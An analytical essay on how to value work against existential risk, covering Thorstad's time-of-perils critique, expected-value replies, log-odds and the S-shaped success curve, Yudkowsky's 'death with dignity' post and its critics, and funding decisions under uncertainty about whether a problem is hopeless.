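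How long the danger lasts matters a great deal to the foundation. Cutting A from 90 to 89 per cent is worth 9.5v only if the risk falls to 0.1 per cent immediately after this century. If another century as dangerous as this one comes first, the same cut is worth about 0.9v, and if two more do, about 0.1v.

### What the past says about the future

It isn't obvious that the risk will fall. Pessimists usually say the danger is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful than today's. Thorstad points out that the risk should rise by that reasoning.

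One commenter on the online version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, replied that a temporary danger is no more surprising than the alternatives. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low. A constant risk of even 1 per cent a century would have given our species less than one chance in a trillion of lasting 300,000 years. If the risk is high now, something has changed recently, and the risk may stay high or come down again. The commenter could think of many dangers to a single person that rise and then pass, such as an infection or a gunshot that misses, but hardly any that stay at one in four period after period.

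Another commenter answered that several ordinary patterns suggest the danger will last. Sudden changes may be rare, in which case the next one probably won't come soon, or the risk may follow a rising trend and get worse. The first commenter still did not think a time of perils was wildly improbable, but accepted that general considerations might count against it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Such comparisons can't settle much, because the risk depends on particular technologies and on what people do about them.

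### Wisdom and wealth

Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity would be safe only once its wisdom caught up. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still young and may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why those virtues should grow quickly or how much they would reduce the risk. A fall from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent is a 2,000-fold reduction.

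He tests the idea on unity and patience. A country with a twentieth of the world's people has some reason to protect everyone, but it may count only its own citizens. If all countries acted as one, they would count the safety of twenty times as many people, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important. As for patience, some countries have created commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

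The calculation about unity is less damaging than it looks. Caring twenty times more about safety might not make the world twenty times safer, but it could make it a thousand times safer if effective precautions were cheap and countries had neglected them because each waited for the others to pay. But Thorstad is right that the argument from wisdom includes no estimate of this kind.

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) makes a more detailed argument from economics. In its model, people divide their labour and research between producing things to consume and producing safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and their lives become more valuable to them. A society that allocates its resources well therefore moves more and more of them into safety. The risk may rise for a time, but it eventually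 falls, forming an upside-down U. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some of them have proposed for pollution.

How fast the risk falls matters as much as whether it falls. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and halves every century after that, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk is instead 20 per cent divided by two in the second century, by three in the third, by four in the fourth and so on, it also approaches zero, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain. Aschenbrenner's result similarly requires safety measures to reduce risk fast enough to keep up with the danger from growing consumption.

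Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has three objections:

- Most pessimists fear AI and engineered diseases, and those dangers come from technology more than from consumption.
- Research into safety can be dangerous too. The technology that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks that developing it now would be a bad idea.
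- The model assumes that society allocates its resources well. In reality, each country would like others to pay for the world's safety, and elections reward quick results.

In a later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) answer part of the first objection by treating technology itself as the source of danger. They argue that faster technological progress usually makes an eventual catastrophe less likely, even if it raises the risk for a while. One reason is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. Goff (2025) explains this as the area under a curve whose height is the risk at each moment. Moving through the same stages faster makes the curve narrower and the area smaller. If, for example, humanity spent 50 years at a stage with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the total risk would be about 9.5 per cent. Passing through it in 25 years would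 cut the total to about 4.9 per cent. The other reason is that people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

However, acceleration can increase the overall risk if policy fails badly enough or if rapid progress is itself dangerous. The 23 December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good reason not to assume that stopping all technological progress would be safe, but it isn't evidence that governments will spend enough on safety, so Thorstad's third objection still stands.

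### Settling other worlds

Sagan, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Elon Musk have all argued that humanity would be safer if it lived on more than one planet. A single asteroid can't hit both the Earth and Mars, but natural disasters make up a tiny part of the risk in Ord's estimates, so removing them would barely change the total. Thorstad doubts that Martian settlers could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth, and he thinks people able to infect everyone on Earth with a deadly virus could probably get it to Mars too.

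Thorstad accepts that settlements light years apart might be much safer, since a disaster would take years to travel between them. But they would take millennia to build, and the main term in his formula shrinks with each perilous century. A commenter on the online version thought the number of settlements might double every century. Thorstad replied that this would mean over a million in twenty centuries, although the nearest star system is more than four light years away. The commenter answered that settlements needn't be on planets, and that about ten, some perhaps on asteroids, would be enough to protect against disasters other than deliberate attacks on every outpost.

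This disagreement is mostly about whether one cause could destroy all the settlements. If each of ten settlements has a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in a century, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance of something that would kill everyone everywhere, the total risk is about 1 per cent, and adding another thousand settlements wouldn't lower it. Space settlement might therefore greatly reduce the danger from nuclear war and many diseases, but someone whose pessimism is mainly about AI has less reason to count on it.

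### Whether advanced AI would end the danger

Thorstad says in a footnote that he won't address the argument that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a serious gap, since many pessimists expect AI to cause the danger and then, if things go well, to remove it. Carl Shulman, who researches AI and existential risk, gave a version of this argument in a comment on the online paper. He expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He thinks cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and local production would help societies recover from disruption. AI that shares human aims would block hostile AI and could enforce treaties against dangerous weapons for billions of years.

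If Shulman is right, the perilous period might last less than a century. N would be 1, and even a 90 per cent risk would add to the value of work on AI. Humanity may gain the protection that Shulman describes if it learns to build AI safely, but if it survives because governments ban the most powerful systems, it will remain in danger for as long as somebody might break the ban.

David Bernard, writing for Rethink Priorities, lists 18 claims that a strong version of the AI argument may need. They cover whether AI is dangerous now, whether it can later make the world safe, whether the future would be good, and how to value future lives. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.00038 per cent chance of being true. At 75 per cent each, the figure would be 0.56 per cent. Bernard cautions that these numbers are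 only illustrative, because some claims may be unnecessary and many are probably correlated.

They also make the hypothesis look less likely to a pessimist than it should. Someone who already fears AI has accepted the claims about present danger, and the claims about ethics and the quality of future life have no bearing on whether the risk will fall. Five of the 18 are directly about AI making the world safe:

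- It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It prevents anyone from deploying a hostile AI later.
- It goes on sharing human aims indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever controls it.
- No unknown danger remains that it can't handle.

If these five claims are independent, a probability of 75 per cent for each gives 24 per cent for all five, and a probability of 50 per cent for each gives 3 per cent. The claim about lasting alignment seems especially hard to support with evidence, since nobody has observed any AI system for even one century. A single AI strong enough to keep the peace for ever might also require surveillance that people would reject, or become the tool of a permanent dictatorship.

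### Dangers that happen once and dangers that continue

The Simple Model assumes that humanity faces the same chance of existential catastrophe every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some risks don't recur in this way. Nuclear war is a continuing risk, because it could happen in any year in which countries have nuclear weapons. But the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, which humanity faces only once, as the world passes from one state to another.

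Some feared dangers may not exist. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that it destroys humanity if it is possible. The overall risk is 20 per cent. The risk ends if superintelligence turns out to be impossible or if humanity survives its arrival. Humanity therefore has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this risk altogether. A model that repeated the 20 per cent risk every century would leave only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries.

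This is a strong objection to using an estimate of AI risk as a forecast for every later century. It doesn't show that the total risk will fall, because each new technology might bring another dangerous transition. A civilisation that had to get through one every century would be in much the same position as one rolling a die each century.

Moving faster reduces the time people spend exposed to a continuing risk, but it doesn't necessarily reduce a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), explain that if acceleration only brings forward the date of a dangerous experiment, the total risk is unchanged. If running more experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous, faster growth increases the risk. By the same reasoning, delaying a transition helps only if people use the time to make it safer, or if the world becomes safer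 in the meantime.

### What the models say in numbers

Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth in the value of the world. The patterns of risk are constant risk, a single time of perils, two perilous periods separated by a calmer one, and a gradual exponential decline. The report calls the perilous periods great filters, meaning hurdles a civilisation must clear to last.

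For a programme that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, Muñoz Morán obtains these values, measured in years of the world as it is today:

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | S-shaped growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
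| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If the value of the world doesn't grow, the programme is about 18 times as valuable in a time of perils as under constant risk. With cubic growth, it is about 160,000 times as valuable, because humanity lasts long enough to enjoy the growth. The growth pattern matters even more. In a time of perils, the programme is about six million times as valuable with cubic growth as with constant value.

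A second filter lowers the values by only about 18 per cent, roughly what one would expect if humanity had an 80 per cent chance of getting through it. A second filter with a 90 per cent risk would lower them far more. The gradual decline in risk hardly helps if value is constant, because at the rate Muñoz Morán chose, most of the danger comes before the risk has fallen far.

The report also works through a larger programme that halves the risk for five years. It assumes an annual risk of about 0.22 per cent for a century, or 20 per cent in total, and then 0.01 per cent a year. If the universe ends after 10,000 years, the programme is worth about 28.6 years of today's world, because it raises the odds of survival by a little over half a percentage point and the expected length of the future is about 5,100 years.

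A post-peril risk of 0.01 per cent a year adds up to about 1 per cent a century. At that rate the chance of lasting another million years is about 4 in 10^44. Shulman expects a far lower risk, and on his assumptions the values would be much higher. Muñoz Morán warns against relying on any particular figure, because there is so little evidence for choosing between the patterns.

### The reply from uncertainty

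Defenders of risk reduction don't have to prove that the danger will pass. They can say that it might, and that this possibility is valuable enough to dominate the average. Suppose the foundation gives 10 per cent credence to the case in which a cut of one tenth is worth 160v, and 90 per cent to the Simple Model, in which the cut is worth 0.1v. The expected value is

0.10 × 160v + 0.90 × 0.1v = 16.09v.

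That is about 160 times the value under the Simple Model, even though the foundation thinks the Simple Model is very probably correct. At 1 per cent credence in the time of perils, the cut would still be worth about 1.7v. The time of perils would contribute less than 0.1v only if the credence fell below about one in 1,600.

Shulman makes this argument with a much higher credence, because he thinks humanity is more than 50 per cent likely to reach a robustly safe state. In his view, Thorstad's conclusion requires more than 99 per cent confidence that humanity won't reach one. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure of the right discount rate, the lowest plausible rate determines how much the very distant future counts.

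The same effect appears with extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this figure is at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, while a risk of 0.01 per cent gives it a 37 per cent chance. Someone who finds the two equally credible should put the chance at about 18 per cent. Calculating the chance from the average of the two rates would give 0.4 per cent, which is far too low.

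The reply suggests a credence of 5 or 10 per cent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author called the figure "just my subjective judgement" and was more open to a higher figure than to a lower one. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that a vast future can have a small expected value only if its probability falls as fast as its size grows, and that anyone unsure whether it falls that fast should still assign that future a large expected value. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues similarly that even a 1 per cent chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous, so it isn't enough for Thorstad to call the evidence for a time of perils inconclusive.

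The defenders are right that someone who maximises expected value can't treat a probably false claim as false. But their argument works only if the credence in that claim is reasonable, and it can't establish what that credence should be.

### How small a probability can carry the case

Thorstad replied in the December 2025 post *Epistemics (Part 10)* on his blog, where he called this style of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". The strong form of the hypothesis combines four claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks that such a detailed prediction should be given a very low probability at first, and a higher one only if evidence supports it.

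He compares it with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. That would matter greatly if it were true, but nobody should give it a 1 per cent chance just because the stakes are high. Chappell replied that he finds a time of perils far more credible than that, and that he only meant his numbers to show how expected value works. The comparison seems unfair, because Shulman's account describes several ways technology could make people safer, while nobody has described anything that would lead to the carols. But Shulman's account doesn't show how likely those ways are to work, or to keep working for a million years.

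Thorstad also objects to using the reply repeatedly. A defender might accept a factor of ten for doubts about lasting safety, another ten for doubts about population growth, and another ten for doubts about whether the programme will work. Each concession seems tolerable, but together they divide the programme's value by 1,000. A programme that started out 500 times as good as the best health charity would end up half as good.

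Some defenders start with such large numbers that this hardly affects their conclusion. Their difficulty is that the most extreme possibilities then dominate the calculation. A post-peril risk of one in 10,000 makes the foundation's cut worth 160v, while a risk of one in a million makes it worth 16,000v. If the foundation gives 10 per cent credence to the first case and 1 per cent to the second, the less likely case contributes ten times as much to the total. An even safer future might contribute still more, despite being less likely.

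Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) deals with this more carefully than either side of the exchange. Tarsney averages over many possible rates for the events that could wipe out the effects of today's actions, including later extinction, rather than assuming a single rate. He finds that the case for improving the far future looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Bernard takes a similar position about AI. He thinks a low credence in the strong version of the argument is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1 per cent. Whether people should act on such probabilities is partly a moral question.

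### Which worlds the work would help

Averaging can also go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose the foundation thinks the risk per century is constant for ever, and is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Its average estimate of this century's risk is about 10 per cent. Survival is worth 5v in the dangerous world and 1,000v in the safe one, so its average estimate of what survival is worth is about 500v. It might then conclude that cutting the risk by a tenth, or one percentage point, is worth about 5v.

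The correct value of this cut is 0.1v, as it is under any constant risk. The foundation has combined the high risk of one world with the long future of the other, which makes its work look 50 times as valuable as it is. A commenter on Thorstad's online paper warned against mixing assumptions in this way.

The mistake is easy to make because survival is evidence of safety. In this example, anyone still alive after ten centuries should be about 90 per cent confident that they live in the safe world, and their estimate of the risk per century should fall from 10 to about 2 per cent. The survivors have learned that they were probably in the safe world all along, but neither world has become safer. To justify a high value for today's work, the foundation needs credence in a world that is dangerous now and will be safe later, not just uncertainty about a constant level of risk.

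Even in such a world, the work must make humanity more likely to reach safety, not just delay a catastrophe. The time of perils model assumes that the risks in each century are independent, so people who avoid a catastrophe this century face the usual odds in the next. Real dangers may carry over from one period to the next. If a treaty stops a government from building a doomsday weapon this year, but the government builds and uses it as soon as the treaty lapses, the treaty has delayed the catastrophe without making a safe future more likely. Critics complain that defenders commonly multiply the chance of reaching safety by its value without modelling how a programme would change that chance. Muñoz Morán's models don't fill this gap, because they take the size and duration of the reduction in risk as given.

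The foundation therefore can't justify a grant just by giving 10 per cent credence to a time of perils. It also has to explain how the grant would help humanity get through that time. A method for making AI safe that every later developer could use might help, but a six-month delay that nobody used to prepare probably wouldn't.

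## How far effort can move poor odds

Every formula so far takes a reduction in risk as given, such as one percentage point off catastrophe A. In practice, the foundation has to estimate how far $100 million would reduce the risk from a problem that nobody has solved. That estimate depends heavily on the relationship between effort and safety, and on one influential view, effort achieves least when the odds of survival are worst.

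### Log-odds and the S-shaped curve

Survival odds have so far meant a probability. Gamblers and statisticians also describe chances as a ratio, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20 per cent chance of survival is a ratio of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

L = ln(P/(1 − P)).

The log odds, L, are zero when P is 50 per cent, about −3.9 when it is 2 per cent, and about +3.9 when it is 98 per cent. A graph of P against L is called the logistic curve. It is shaped like a stretched S, almost flat at the bottom, steepest in the middle and almost flat again at the top.

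Now suppose that each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival. If P is the probability of survival, a small increase in the log-odds raises P by about that increase multiplied by P(1 − P). Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent, the odds rise from 1 to 1.105 and the chance rises to about 52.5 per cent. If it is 2 per cent, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0226 and the chance rises only to about 2.2 per cent.

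| Survival odds before | After a push of 0.1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| 98% | 98.2% | 0.2 |

The curve is equally flat at both ends. Someone who thinks humanity has a 98 per cent chance of survival and someone who thinks it has a 2 per cent chance should expect the same effort to raise that chance by the same small amount.

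In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky used the curve to argue for giving up on some projects. An investor wants to make a start-up's trading drones secure, but its boss has no interest in security. She reasons that raising the chance of success from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable. A security expert answers that good advice might improve the boss's odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, which would still leave him almost no chance. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15 per cent chance of success to about 47 per cent.

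This doesn't mean that a group at the bottom of the curve should stop. Raising the chance of survival from 2 to 50 per cent takes about 39 pushes of 0.1. The first adds 0.2 percentage points, the last adds 2.5, and the average is about 1.2. A government that could arrange all 39 should therefore value each push at about six times what the first would be worth to a lone funder.

On this curve, the foundation also has less reason to abandon A than one might expect. A push of 0.1 against A raises the chance of surviving it from 10 to 10.9 per cent, and the chance of surviving both catastrophes from 9.5 to 10.4 per cent. The same push against B raises the overall chance by less than 0.05 percentage points. When the risks are independent, the overall gain from a small push is the size of the push multiplied by the overall chance of survival and by the risk it acts on. A small push of a given size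 therefore does the most good against the most likely catastrophe, even when that catastrophe is very likely.

### Other ways effort might pay off

Nobody has shown that existential risks follow the logistic curve. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2020) points out that statisticians use log-odds largely because the mathematics is convenient, which is not evidence that the world behaves that way. Howes wanted a scale on which each step down in extinction risk would deserve the same spending, but did not find one.

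A better reason to expect some kind of S-curve is that nobody knows how much preparation survival requires. Suppose humanity survives if its preparations reach a certain level. Extra effort then makes the difference only if it moves preparations past that level. If people's beliefs about the required level put most of the probability in the middle of the range, the chance of survival traces an S as preparations improve. Someone who thinks humanity is on the flat bottom of the curve believes the required level is almost certainly far above current preparations. That is a specific belief about how hard the problem is, and a low chance of survival doesn't establish it.

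The simplest alternative is a straight line, where each dollar reduces the risk by the same number of percentage points. Elga and colleagues assumed this when they worked out how to divide a budget. The starting odds then don't affect how much a dollar reduces a single risk.

Effort reduces a high risk even more in a model of layered defences, which Howes takes from work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. In this model, a disaster causes extinction only if it starts, spreads and then kills the survivors. The risk of extinction is the product of the three probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the risk. A risk of 90 per cent would fall to 45 per cent. Halving the ratio of death to survival instead, as the logistic curve suggests, would lower the ratio from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, and the risk only to about 82 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, the two kinds of halving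 give almost the same result, so people who study small risks rarely need to choose between them.

Consider a programme that would raise the survival odds from 50 to 52.5 per cent. What it would do from other starting points depends on the model:

| Gain in points if survival odds start at | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Straight line | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
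| Fixed proportion of the risk | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At 2 per cent, the most favourable model gives about 24 times the gain of the least favourable. But the bottom row is hard to believe at very high risk. For three equal layers to produce a 90 per cent risk, each must fail about 97 per cent of the time, and halving that rate is probably much harder than cutting a failure rate from 10 per cent to 5.

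When survival depends on reaching a known threshold, a single contribution may not change the odds at all. Suppose survival needs a treaty with ten signatories. If only two countries will ever sign, persuading a third makes no difference, but if nine have already signed, persuading one more is enough. A pessimist who faces a threshold should therefore consider how many others are likely to contribute.

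### Why neglected problems can repay effort

People seldom know where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, deals with this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He supposes that a problem yields completely once total spending reaches some amount, and that we don't know that amount even to within a factor of ten. As a rough model, he treats every doubling between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y as equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

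ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

If the cost could be anything from $10 million to $100 billion, each doubling of total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $50 billion to $100 billion, for a five-thousandth of the money.

If others have already spent $100 million on a problem without success, the foundation's $100 million would double the total and have about a 10 per cent chance of solving it. If they had already spent $10 billion, the chance would be about 0.4 per cent. Even if the neglected problem, with $100 million already spent, had only a 10 per cent chance of being soluble and the crowded one, with $10 billion, had a 90 per cent chance, the foundation's money would still be more likely to solve the neglected one. Its chance of success would be 1 per cent, against about 0.4 per cent for the crowded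 problem.

So when the odds are poor because hardly anyone has tried, more effort can still bring large gains. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, adds that errors about the difficulty matter less than one might fear, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of difficulty. If the highest plausible cost of the neglected problem were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the foundation's 10 per cent would fall only to 6 per cent.

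The exceptions are problems that are very probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that are clearly out of reach for now, such as sending people to other stars. Both are a poor use of effort however few people work on them. Neglect can also be a bad sign if experts looked at the problem and decided not to pursue it.

Whole fields of research seem to show diminishing returns of this kind. Cotton-Barratt (2015) notes in *The law of logarithmic returns* that American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace while spending on research has grown exponentially. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but better returns in young ones. Counting leading scientists is a crude measure of progress, and preventing a war may not be much like discovering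 drugs.

Work to prevent an existential catastrophe also has a deadline, because a solution that arrives afterward is worthless. Fusion research, by contrast, may fail this decade and succeed in the next. If A might come in five years or in thirty, an extra dollar now probably matters more in the five-year case, because other people will have had less time to do the work.

### "Death with dignity"

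Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 is about how to keep going at the very bottom of the S-shaped curve. He thought humanity's prospects with AI were so bad that doubling its chances would "only take them from 0% to 0%", and few people can stay motivated by that. He therefore suggested that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he defined as humanity's log-odds of survival. On that scale the S becomes a straight line, and a project that doubles a tiny chance adds one "bit" of dignity, however small the chance was.

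Each bit doubles the odds of survival, so about 20 bits would raise a one-in-a-million chance to one in two. Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits would mean survival, but warned readers not to get their hopes up. He expected that a few projects would contribute a few bits each, and that more bad news and then death would follow.

Despite the name, he rejects the idea that dignity means accepting death calmly and giving up the fight, since that would not raise the log-odds. He does let the curve's slope guide how hard he works. He worked hardest, to the point of burnout, when he put survival at around 50 per cent, and by 2022 he was allowing himself some time off.

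Scoring programmes by log-odds can lead a funder to choose one that adds less to the chance of survival. Suppose the foundation thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent. One programme would add 0.5 to the log-odds, but only if the chance is 0.1 per cent. Another would add 0.1, but only if it is 50 per cent. The first programme adds five times as much dignity on average. Yet it raises the average chance of survival by about 0.03 percentage points, while the second raises it by 1.25, roughly forty times as much. Log-odds may help motivate a person, but grants should go where they add the most probability of survival.

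#### Convenient facts and desperate acts

Much of the post warns against things that desperate people do, such as assuming whatever would make a favourite scheme work, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. Yudkowsky replies that people never stop at one such assumption. They assume away each unpleasant fact they meet, until they are planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. If five assumptions each have a 20 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about one in 3,000. He thinks such an argument could justify at most one improbable assumption in a lifetime, and that the people who make these arguments don't keep count of their assumptions.

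He also writes that in a new and hostile field, a plan that seems 40 per cent likely to work has practically no chance. If humanity does survive, he expects it will be because something turned out better than the experts' models implied and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to use the opportunity.

The other warning is against breaking moral rules because the world is at stake. When asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people immediately think of the damage to trust, the chance of arrest and the harm to their cause. Others think only of the money reaching the poor, and Yudkowsky tells them to stop calculating expected values altogether. He doesn't believe any extreme act would save the world, and adds, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." Lying to keep the public calm would also backfire, because nobody would believe the liars when a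 real chance of survival appeared.

A reader objected that people should break a moral rule if doing so raised the chance of survival by even one in 100,000. Another answered that people who estimate gains that small often mistake a loss for a gain. The second reader has the stronger argument. Even survival odds of 2 per cent can fall, and a stunt that discredits everyone working on the problem could lower them by about as much as a success would raise them.

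#### The replies

Many readers disliked the name. A popular comment under the post said it amounted to giving up. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, wrote a longer reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Ladish accepts the aim of maximising log-odds but finds the language depressing, because most people associate "dying with dignity" with terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Outs are the cards that could still turn the game for a player who is losing badly. The player works out which cards those are and plays as if one of them will come.

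Commenters pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, while people facing AI don't know all their outs. Someone who wrongly believes that only one out is left may ruin the others while pursuing it. If one of the outs is that things are less dire than they seem, ordinary careful play is usually best. Ladish's phrase may be more cheerful, but it makes it easier to make the mistake Yudkowsky was trying to prevent.

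The evidence on motivation is anecdotal and mixed. Ladish reports that a leading alignment researcher lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. One commenter on the original post wrote that the post had finally convinced them to work on the problem. Because people may react differently, these cases don't show whether such language reduces total effort.

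In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that humanity is not at the bottom of the curve. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 per cent even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Aligning AI of roughly human ability might be easy, and such AI could then help to control later systems. A bed net full of holes can still prevent malaria, and he thinks most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, looked messy up close.

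This disagreement matters for the value of effort, because on the logistic curve a push does about 90 times as much at 10 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. It also changes what people should do. Someone who thinks only a miracle can help will mostly try to buy time and find brilliant researchers, while Karnofsky also sees value in security, safety standards and good relations with regulators. He admits that his picture is vague. Part of his hope rested on the AI of 2023 having had little training by trial and error, which he expected to change and which has since changed.

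### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for now

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares try to change a different set of odds. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", calls for delaying superintelligence everywhere until developers can guarantee alignment. A critical review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the book's main demands as an international moratorium on large-scale AI training, monitoring of the chips it needs, and willingness to enforce both by military means. Soares has continued to argue for a global halt, including in the podcast *The AI Doomers*.

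The demand for a treaty fits the pessimism of 2022 better than it may seem. In the drone dialogue, the expert thinks advising the careless boss is futile but suggests that the investor might back a rival project run by someone more careful. A treaty is likewise a different route from safety research. Each route has its own curve, and being at the bottom of one is weak evidence about where we are on the other.

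It is uncertain whether a treaty is further up its curve. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes MIRI as betting that the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond to a blunt one. Ethics Unwrapped doubts that a campaign for delay can succeed, and the critical review objects that persuading world leaders to sign a treaty "is not a plan". These criticisms are reasons to lower the estimated probability of success, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a moratorium would remove so much risk that even a small chance of achieving one could be worth pursuing.

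### When nobody knows whether a problem is hopeless

The foundation will rarely be sure that effort against A is useless. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident that its $100 million would do nothing, and 20 per cent confident that it would add five percentage points to the odds of survival. The expected gain is

0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 5 = 1 percentage point.

Cotton-Barratt gives the same rule in a comment on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. If a problem has probability p of being solvable, work on it is worth p times as much as it would be if the problem were known to be solvable.

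It makes sense to design the work for the case in which it can succeed. If A is hopeless, the choice of laboratory makes no difference, so the trustees should pick the one that would do best if A can be prevented. But they should count the hopeless case when deciding whether to fund the work at all. Suppose another programme would certainly add two points. A trustee who says "we have to assume A can be prevented" will compare five points with two and choose A, even though the chance that A is hopeless reduces the expected gain from five points to one.

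The hopeless case also matters if the plan can do harm there. Suppose a secret crash programme has a 20% chance of working and adding five percentage points to the odds of survival, and an 80% chance of provoking rivals and lowering the odds by 1.5 points. Its expected effect is 0.20 × 5 − 0.80 × 1.5, a loss of 0.2 points, which planners would miss if they considered only the case where it works.

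Sometimes the foundation can learn more before committing itself. Suppose a $10 million pilot has a 50 per cent chance of showing progress if A can be prevented, and no chance if it can't. Since the trustees think there is a 20 per cent chance that A can be prevented, the pilot has a 10 per cent chance of showing progress. If it does, they will know the work is worthwhile. If it doesn't, their confidence that A can be prevented will fall to about 11 per cent.

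Suppose the best alternative would add 0.8 points for $100 million, while spending everything on A has an expected gain of one point. The trustees could do better than either by running the pilot, then putting the remaining $90 million into A if it shows progress and into the alternative if it doesn't. Even if the pilot itself achieves nothing and returns are proportional to spending, the expected gain is 0.10 × 4.5 + 0.90 × 0.72, or about 1.1 points. A pilot doesn't help if the catastrophe would arrive before the results.

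### Whether a precise probability of doom matters

Arguing about p(doom) may be a poor use of time. The online post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that any figure above 1 per cent would make AI the most important existential risk, and that the list of useful projects would be much the same at 1 per cent as at 99. Commenters added that people instead need to know how much a project would change the risk.

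That last point is right, and it is why Yudkowsky would rather discuss policies than probabilities. But the post's claim about ranking holds only if no other risk exceeds 1 per cent, and Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, or about 3 per cent. If the risk from AI were 2 per cent, it would not be the largest on Ord's list.

Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 1 is as valuable as cutting it from 99 per cent to 90 if the future after survival is the same, because both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival. The post's author claims in the comments that both cuts multiply the expected value of the future by ten, but only the second does. The first raises the chance of survival from 90 to 99 per cent, which increases the expected value by a tenth.

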